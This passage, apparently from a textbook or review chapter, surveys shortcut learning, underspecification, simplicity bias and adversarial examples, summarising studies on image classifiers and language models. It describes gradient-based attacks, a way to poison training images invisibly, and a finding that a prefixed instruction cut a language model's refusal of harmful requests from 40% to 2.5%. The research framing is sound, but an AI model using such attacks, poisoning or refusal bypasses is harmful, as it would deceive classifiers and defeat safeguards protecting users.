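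A weaker background cue would still have some effect. If it matched the label in 70% of the photographs, its log-odds would be 0.85, and the best predictor would follow the shape whenever the two disagreed. But it would assign "cow" a lower probability for a cow on sand than for a cow on grass. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, states more generally that the best predictor depends on any feature that still carries information about the label once the intended features are known. In Rajput's linear example, the label is the sum of an intended part, an unwanted part with weight ρ, and noise, and a predictor that ignores the unwanted part has an average squared error at least ρ² higher. Rajput treats calling the feature unwanted as a separate judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics.

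*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives surgical ink as a real example. The doctor who outlined a mole may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so the best predictor for a collection of such photographs would use the ink.

### When many predictors score the same

Now suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and is clearly cow-shaped, and every camel stands on sand and is clearly camel-shaped. A predictor that follows the background scores 100%, and so does one that follows the shape. Either can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero by becoming more confident. Testing on held-back photographs can't separate them either, because none shows a cow on sand. In the new region, however, the background predictor scores 10% and the shape predictor scores 100%.

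D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training pipeline (the data, the type of model and the fitting procedure) is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes it as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

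Even a model with two adjustable numbers can have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic governed by β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D*, the number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not β or *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 5 and β = 0.15 with *D* = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. But under the standard equations, 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting program happened to start.

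When a large network has more adjustable numbers than training examples, many settings of those numbers can fit the examples exactly. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer is random and stays fixed. Two such networks had the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift of the inputs, designed to affect one of them, tripled that network's error and barely changed the other's.

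### Fifty networks and a thousand genetic scores

To find out whether this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They also made 30 fine-tuned versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, by continuing its training on the smaller ImageNet data set. They tested all the networks on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a collection of images that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

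| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on ordinary images did not help predict which networks would do better on the distorted ones. Individual answers varied more than one would expect from the averages. On ObjectNet, two of the ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 51% of images, compared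 with 16% on ordinary ImageNet.

But the differences between networks are much smaller than the drop in accuracy they all showed. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, so most of the failure has a cause that all 50 runs share. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative, because changing the seed explores only some of the predictors that the pipeline could return. There may be a ResNet-50 that scores 75.9% on ordinary images and also does well on pixelated ones, but these runs don't show that one exists.

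In a smaller medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting values. The researchers then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between networks on these 287 photographs than on the 3,712 in the standard test set, and the difference was more than the smaller sample would explain (*p* = 0.007). The researchers also compared how well two of the networks' stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two networks did almost equally well on the four familiar camera types, but their results clearly differed on the new one.

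A similar test of ten skin-condition classifiers was less conclusive. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between classifiers than overall accuracy did, but for three of the four types tested, the variation could be due to chance. For the fourth, the *p*-value was 0.03, which is weak evidence from one of four tests. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

Genetic risk scores have the same problem, even though they don't use neural networks. A risk score is a weighted sum over genetic variants, many of which people nearly always inherit together. Researchers therefore group the variants into clusters and use one from each. The choice hardly matters within the original population, but in people with different ancestry, the chosen variant may not be inherited with the one that affects the trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the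 eye, each with a different choice of variants, from data on mostly British volunteers. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British volunteers. Their performance varied far more on "non-British" volunteers, and its correlation with performance on British volunteers was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). A standard rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the British volunteers, and no better on the others.

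D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated about equally well with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. For many professions, the researchers then compared how similar each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. D'Amour and Heller report that the random seed affected how strongly a model relied on associations between gender and occupation.

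### Variation between runs in later language models

D'Amour and colleagues studied models that are now old, and newer evidence on language models is mixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), with nine new seeds for each size. Training mostly went the same way regardless of the seed, except in a few outlying runs.

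Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models' probabilities for the next word. Early in training, models with different seeds quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, except for the smaller models, slowly converged again. This last phase was faster in larger models. Models agreed more reliably on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content. If the trend with size continues, seeds should matter less for today's largest models, though perhaps not for their output on rare subjects.

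Two models with the same loss can differ in what they learn next. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 266 training runs at the point where each had reached nearly the same loss on held-out text. After identical fine-tuning, the models differed widely in how well they generalized. In a further experiment, the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variation in the results. Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone made a seed good. In runs that combined one seed's starting weights with another's data order, the seeds' original scores no longer predicted the outcome.

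Overall scores can also hide variation in specific abilities. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports on models with 3 billion parameters, each trained with three seeds. An average over many tasks varied by 0.5 points between seeds, while a test of grammar varied by 1.6. An average naturally varies less than a single test, so this contrast is weaker than the one in the image experiments. Still, the grammar scores varied enough to change the apparent effect of an extra stage of training on artificial languages, which seemed to harm grammar slightly with one seed (−0.3 points) and help it with another (+0.9). *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in smaller models, the extra stage sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another with an identical set-up.

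Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between fine-tuning runs about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest, because those error bars reflect only the choice of test questions.

Most of these models are small by 2026 standards. Training a leading model several times just to compare the copies would be very expensive, so there is little direct evidence about how much they would differ.

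### Simple features

Nearly all networks trained on the unambiguous cows and camels may use the same feature, even though grass and shape are equally good predictors. If the seed alone decided between them, half of the networks might use the grass and half the shape. A learning procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it more likely to learn one of several rules that fit the data equally well.

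*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies neural networks' preference for simple features. It counts a feature as simpler when a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the labels as well as possible using that feature. A feature that is positive for one label and negative for the other needs one piece. A feature whose values alternate between the labels in five bands needs four, and one with seven bands needs six.

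Shah and colleagues trained networks on inputs with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's ranking of the examples to chance, while shuffling all the banded features had no effect on the ranking, even when there were 249 of them.

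An experiment with images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Zeros appeared with cars, and ones with trucks. Four types of network all used the digit and ignored the photograph, although a network trained on the photographs alone told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

In those experiments, the simple feature was at least as good as the others. Shah and colleagues then made it worse, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the seven-band features still predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks scored 100%. Including it had therefore lowered their accuracy by about five points, even on test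 examples from the same distribution as the training data. The networks scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples, so they had probably memorised many of those that the simple feature got wrong. That left little training loss to push them towards the better features.

Shah and colleagues searched extensively over training settings without solving the problem, though they note that other settings might solve it. Averaging the predictions of several networks didn't help much either, because they all relied on the same feature.

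These data are artificial, designed so that one can count the cuts. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on such data because there was no rigorous general definition of a feature. Nobody knows how many cuts it takes to recognise a cow by its shape. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the features people call spurious tend to be simple.

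### Features that are easy to extract

How easy a feature is to learn depends on its size as well as the number of cuts. Grass, for example, often fills much more of a photograph than the cow does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input.

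Hermann and colleagues made artificial data with two features. The intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so at most 90% of the time. They varied the shortcut's availability by multiplying its contribution to the input by a factor of up to about 64. Because the two features were correlated, the best possible predictor would sometimes rely partly on the shortcut, which is the same structural conflict as in the cow example. They therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best predictor did, and called this excess "shortcut bias".

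When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, had almost none.

Hermann and colleagues also used several approximations to derive a formula for very wide two-layer networks. In this formula, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is its average distance from the boundary between the labels, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The formula therefore implies that the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than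 about 1.24 times the other's.

Realistic images show the same tendency. In the Waterbirds dataset, researchers pasted pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's appearance 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, networks made many more mistakes on birds whose background did not match their type, far more than the best possible predictor would have made. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced these mistakes. This is better evidence about cows on grass than the banded features are, because the researchers changed the background and saw the networks' reliance on it change.

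However, availability is hard to measure separately from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than the others.

### How one feature can hold back another

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network learns the easy feature but does not go on to learn the intended one, although in principle it could.

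Each input in their task is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The XOR rule is always right, so the best predictor does not need the shortcut.

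The network has two layers and starts with small random weights. Any weight of the right sign on the third number lowers the loss immediately, so these weights grow exponentially. A weight on the first number helps only in combination with a suitable weight on the second. The weights for XOR also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*.

Soon the network gets nearly every example right from the third number alone. Under the loss that LaBonte and Muthukumar use, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label, so an example with 99% on the right label has a fiftieth of the effect of one with 50%. Most examples therefore have too little effect for the network to learn the XOR rule from them. The examples in which the third number is wrong still have a large effect, but they are too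 rare to make up for the small effect of the rest.

As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even after the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the shortcut weren't there.

The theorem assumes fresh examples at every step, large batches and small starting weights, and it covers only a limited period of training. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so that exceptions become rarer as the inputs get longer. The outcome may differ if the share of exceptions stays fixed. In simulations with *d* = 100, networks learned XOR when exceptions were common enough, but they also kept the shortcut, with separate groups of neurons for the two features.

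LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised single neuron with a fixed fraction λ of examples that are exceptions to the shortcut. Once the shortcut has stopped growing, the XOR feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 if 1% are, and 0.01 if 0.1% are. In this simplified case, the shortcut delays the intended feature, and the delay is longer when there are fewer exceptions.

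Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in deeper image networks. They trained pairs of networks, one on clean images and one on images with an added shortcut, such as a digit in the corner that indicated the label. They shared some layers between the two networks and trained the rest separately to measure how much each part contributed to the errors. No single part was responsible for the errors. Early layers contributed mostly by picking up the shortcut, and later layers by losing information about the intended features. So in these networks too, shortcuts cause errors partly because the network neglects useful features.

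### Telling the causes apart

D’Amour and colleagues suggest comparing networks from identical pipelines to distinguish structural conflict from underspecification. Under structural conflict, the data force every good predictor to use a shortcut, so the networks should all fail in the same way. They may fail in different ways under underspecification, because the data also allow good predictors that do not use the shortcut.

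Differences between runs are good evidence of underspecification. Identical failures are weaker evidence of structural conflict, because a strong inductive bias can also make every run fail the same way. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks all relied on the same simple feature, and their scores varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs, even though a perfect predictor that didn't use that feature was available.

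A second experiment can help. Researchers can retrain the model on data where the shortcut is missing or no longer predicts the label, then test it on held-out data of the same kind.

| Cause | New seeds | Score after removing the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Structural conflict | Same failure | Falls, from 95% to 85% for the cows |
| Underspecification | Failures may differ | Stays the same |
| Inductive bias | Same failure | Stays the same or rises, from 95% to 100% in the experiment with the imperfect simple feature |

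A falling score is ambiguous, because the model may be unable to learn the intended feature from the available data. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, for example, scored much lower on the hospitals it was trained on when both had equal shares of the pneumonia cases. The hospital an X-ray came from had clearly provided information that the network could not get from the lungs. A better network might have found more of that information in the lungs, though probably not all of it.

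The causes can also occur together. In the Waterbirds experiments, the background carried a little information that the bird did not, so the best predictor used the background slightly, but the networks used it much more.

### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can rely on the grammatical form of a question, just as image classifiers can rely on the background of an image. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) opens with a model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech.

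To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or the country a place is in, had its own sentence pattern. They then asked the models for facts using either the usual pattern or one that belonged to another type of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was right 94% of the time with the usual pattern and 40% with the wrong one. The smallest, with 1 billion, fell from 93% to 42%, so size didn't help much. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. But random words in the same pattern cut its accuracy to 13%, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of these results.

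In their experiment, Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words would not reveal the type of fact. This may have left the sentence pattern as the only clue to which fact the model should give. If so, some of the model's reliance on the pattern would reflect structural conflict that the researchers had built into the data, and a model that ignored the pattern could not have done as well in training.

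Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this fine-tuning, on existing data sets. When they asked for the sentiment of short messages and replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate with some instruction patterns and 48% accurate with others. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was 69% and 36% accurate. However, they had sorted the patterns by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, so one would expect it to do worse with the patterns it had already failed on, whatever had caused the failures. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these data, and they did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

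A test of refusals is more direct, because it changes the input and compares the results. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When Shaib and colleagues put before each request an instruction from training data in which the model was never supposed to refuse, it refused only 2.5%. An instruction from a set of mathematics problems raised the rate to 48%. The model's refusals therefore depended on something other than how harmful the request was. The instruction that lowered the rate has a meaning as well as a grammatical form, so the drop alone doesn't show that the form caused it.

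## Predictive features that people cannot see

People can see some of the features a classifier relies on, such as grass in a photograph, but networks also rely on patterns too faint for people to see. Much of what researchers know about these patterns comes from adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with a small change that people hardly notice but that makes a network give the wrong answer.

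### How to fool a classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A network receives each photograph as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 by 32 pixels, with three colours each). An attacker who has the network can calculate how the loss depends on each number, and change each one slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This is like fitting, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The attacker repeats this step many times, keeping the total change within a limit, and the network usually misclassifies the resulting image. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that answer.

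Ilyas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that classified 95.3% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly by altering the 3,072 numbers that make up each image. They measured each change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers. When they allowed changes of length up to 0.5, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.5 would alter each number by 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

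The standard defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer alters images to fool the current network, then trains it on those images with their correct labels. A ResNet-50 trained this way classified 70.9% of images correctly under the same attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 90.8%.

An adversarial example designed to fool one network often fools others too, even if they have a different design and learned from different images. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the networks have all learned the same faint patterns, which help to predict the label, and that the attack reverses those patterns. Many researchers had previously seen adversarial examples as malfunctions, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

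### Useful, robust and non-robust features

To make this precise, Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. They shift and scale every feature *f* so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it correlates with the label at least this strongly:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has done their worst:

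E[ inf<sub>δ∈Δ(*x*)</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of changes that the attacker may make to *x*, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach with those changes. A useful, non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more, so the attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

People choose the set Δ, usually to represent changes too small to matter to them, rather than deriving it from the data. A feature that is robust under one choice of Δ may be non-robust under another. The ordinary training loss doesn't depend on Δ, so it doesn't favor features for being robust.

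### An example with two features

Suppose that both labels are equally common and that each image has two features, with independent noise:

shape = *y* + noise with standard deviation 1
texture = 0.1*y* + noise with standard deviation 0.05

The texture is faint, but it is more reliable than the shape. Its average is two standard deviations from zero, while the average of the shape is only one. If the attacker can make any change of length up to 0.2, the definitions give these values:

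| Feature | Correlation with the label | Correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Texture | 0.89 | −0.89 |

Shape is therefore a robust feature, and texture is a useful, non-robust one.

For bell-shaped data like these, the best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. That gives a weight of 1/1² = 1 for shape and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for texture. When *y* = +1, the score, shape + 40 × texture, averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2.24, so it has the right sign 98.7% of the time.

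The attacker does best by lowering the texture by almost exactly 0.2 and the shape by only 0.005. This lowers the score by 0.2 × √(1² + 40²) = 8.0, so the average score drops from 5 to −3 and accuracy falls to about 9%. A classifier that uses only the shape is still right 79% of the time under attack. Without an attack it is right 84% of the time, nearly 15 points less than the classifier that uses both features, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into the problem.

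### Two ways to measure distance

A change of 0.2 is 0.2 standard deviations of shape but 4 standard deviations of texture, because texture normally varies much less. Both changes count as the same size under the attacker's limit, which uses absolute length, but the best classifier weights features according to size in standard deviations.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a theorem about this mismatch. The attacker in the theorem may make any change but pays a price *C* for its length. A model that has learned the true means and variances then suffers an extra loss of

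Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 + 1/(*C*σ<sub>i</sub>² − 1))² − *d*,

where σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of feature *i* and *d* is the number of features. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the features have the same variance. With *C* = 800, the extra loss in the example is 3.0, nearly all of it from the texture. If shape and texture shared the same total variance equally, it would be 0.01.

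The theorem shows that the vulnerability depends jointly on the spread of the data and the measure of distance someone chose for the attacker. It can't be used to predict how many answers an attack would change, because its loss measures how well the model fits the distribution of the inputs, and the means of the features don't appear in the formula.

### Adversarial training as a prior

In the same setting, Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does. It leaves the learned means alone but makes the model act as if the features were noisier than they are. A true variance *v* becomes

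*v*/2 + 1/λ + √(*v*/λ + *v*²/4),

where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows with the size of the changes allowed. Adding to a tiny variance makes a big difference, so the texture loses most of its weight while the shape keeps nearly all of its own. The theorem gives only rough bounds on λ, so the values in the two middle rows are just illustrations.

| Training | Weight on texture, if shape has 1 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
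|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 98.7% | 9% |
| Adversarial, 1/λ = 0.01 | 6.2 | 94% | 64% |
| Adversarial, 1/λ = 0.1 | 1.0 | 86% | 79% |
| Shape only | 0 | 84% | 79% |

Ilyas and colleagues suggest viewing adversarial training as a way to impose a prior, an assumption someone makes before seeing the data. Here, the assumption is that input changes of equal size should have roughly equal effects on the answer. The data don't support this, because the texture is the better predictor in them. The assumption is instead the developer's expectation about the domain, expressed as a set of changes that shouldn't matter.

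Imposing this expectation doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds this classifier, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which features disappear in this way. Elimadi trained small networks to compress 100 features, 30 strong and 70 faint, into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks given adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four settings tested, while those given ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those settings. This fits the theory, but Elimadi made the features non-robust by making them faint, and the task was reconstruction rather than classification.

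### Filtering features out of a training set

In real photographs, nobody can list the features and their variances. Ilyas and colleagues instead used trained networks to change which features in a training set predict the label. Their first experiment tried to keep only robust features:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mostly on robust features.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
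3. Adjust the starting image's pixels until it produces nearly the same activations as the original image in the network's last layer before the output.
4. Give the result the original image's label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on real photographs.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it shouldn't help predict the label. A control experiment used the same procedure, but with an ordinary network in step 1.

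| Training images | Type of training | Accuracy | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the filtered images produced a fairly robust network, so robustness depends on the training data as well as the training method. The control result is arguably stranger, because a network trained on the control images classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly even though those images look more like the random starting images than like the ones that supplied their labels.

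### Training on labels that look wrong

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong target class. In one version, the target is random. In the other, it is always the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Change the image by a length of at most 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
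4. Label the changed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on real photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
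|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the animals. If the changes had worked only because of quirks in the first network, the second would have learned nothing about real deer from them, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

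The fixed targets are a harder test because a visible cat in that training set reliably predicts the label "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real cats deer. The new network made this kind of error on 16.2% of the test images and answered correctly on 43.7%, so it relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a fixed-target set by attacking a robust network. A network trained on that set gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%. We would expect this result if small changes can't reverse the features that a robust network uses.

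The experiment may also explain why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images. Attacks on the original ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images.

### Leakage of robust features

The random-target result has a possible flaw. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Its original value is uncorrelated with the randomly chosen new label, but an attack towards "cat" might raise it by 0.1 and an attack towards "dog" might lower it by 0.1. The feature would then correlate slightly with the new label, and a network could use that correlation to learn to recognise real cats.

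Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a new linear classifier on the random-target images, using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5% on real images. The right comparison for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%; Goh uses 88%, which is the figure for the ImageNet animals. Robust features can therefore explain part of the random-target result, and more complex robust features might explain more.

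On the fixed-target images, the same method scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed-target version partly because of this problem. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

### Attacks that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained eleven networks and attacked one of them, looking for input changes that made it choose the target class while the other ten, on average, still gave the right answer. This should exclude any pattern that networks generally learn from the data. He repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack, limiting how much each input value could change rather than the overall size of the change.

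| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained network gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the retrained network simply learned to call cats deer, as a person would have done.

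Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can produce adversarial examples, using a task with no faint patterns to exploit. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A network he trained on it was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on nearly every test image.

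Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs therefore won't solve the whole problem. They also point out that a new network learns nothing from the attacks that fail to transfer, as their theory predicts.

Nakkiran's table also weakens one of their other claims. Even with the standard attack, his retrained network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, whereas theirs gave the correct one much more often. When Nakkiran limited the length of the change instead, the correct label was slightly more common, at 33.2% to 27.3%. So non-robust features can be enough to classify photographs, but whether a network relies on them more than on visible shapes depends on the attack and the training.

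Nakkiran also points out that someone who could invisibly alter every training image could make a classifier systematically wrong while leaving the labels correct. Because the labels are symmetric, the fixed-target result implies that the classifier would give a shifted answer, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7% of the time.

### Problems with the definition

Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every distribution has such features. For any robust feature, one can define a second that matches it on every input that occurs in the data but differs on nearby inputs. The second feature is useful and non-robust, but it adds no information about the data. Whether it counts depends on which functions one considers.

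*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a related problem that occurs even with simple weighted sums. In the shape and texture example, suppose that the images also contain a speck of noise, unrelated to the label, with standard deviation 0.01. The feature "shape + 50 × speck" has a correlation of 0.67 with the label, all of it due to the shape. But an attacker can lower the sum by 10 by changing the speck by 0.2, which easily reverses the correlation. The sum therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although it contains no invisible information about the label.

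Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiment rules them out as an explanation. If the original network relied on such a mixture, an attack with fixed targets would change only the speck. The shape would still match the original class, so the new network would link it to the wrong label and fail on real photographs. Since the new network succeeded, the changes must have contained something useful. This reply answers Goh's objection for that experiment, but nobody in the exchange offers a definition that excludes both constructions.

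### Other ways of learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help a network that learns without labels. They tested three label-free methods: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After training a network with each method, they fitted a simple classifier to its activations. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on ordinary images, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

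Among the three methods and ordinary supervised learning, the lowest score was 0.79 with CIFAR-10 images matched to a robust network and 0.31 with images matched to an ordinary network. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

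How the images were made may explain part of this gap. In the non-robust set, the visible picture is random and unrelated to the label. A method that learns without labels would probably pick up the visible picture rather than a faint pattern. Li and colleagues then fitted their classifier on the same images, where the visible picture didn't help predict the label. Their result shows that these features are hard to learn without labels, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the features predict the labels of real photographs.

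Li and colleagues also repeated the robust-feature experiment with a stronger set of attacks. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, a network trained normally on the filtered images was about 12% accurate. Filtering the data therefore protects a network much less than the original results suggested.

### Medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained on the changed images scored well above chance on all five. They reached 59% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, leaked robust features may explain some of this performance.

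They also compared ordinary and adversarial training on clean test images and on images with noise, blur, changed contrast or other damage. OctMNIST contains scans of the retina.

| Data and training | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
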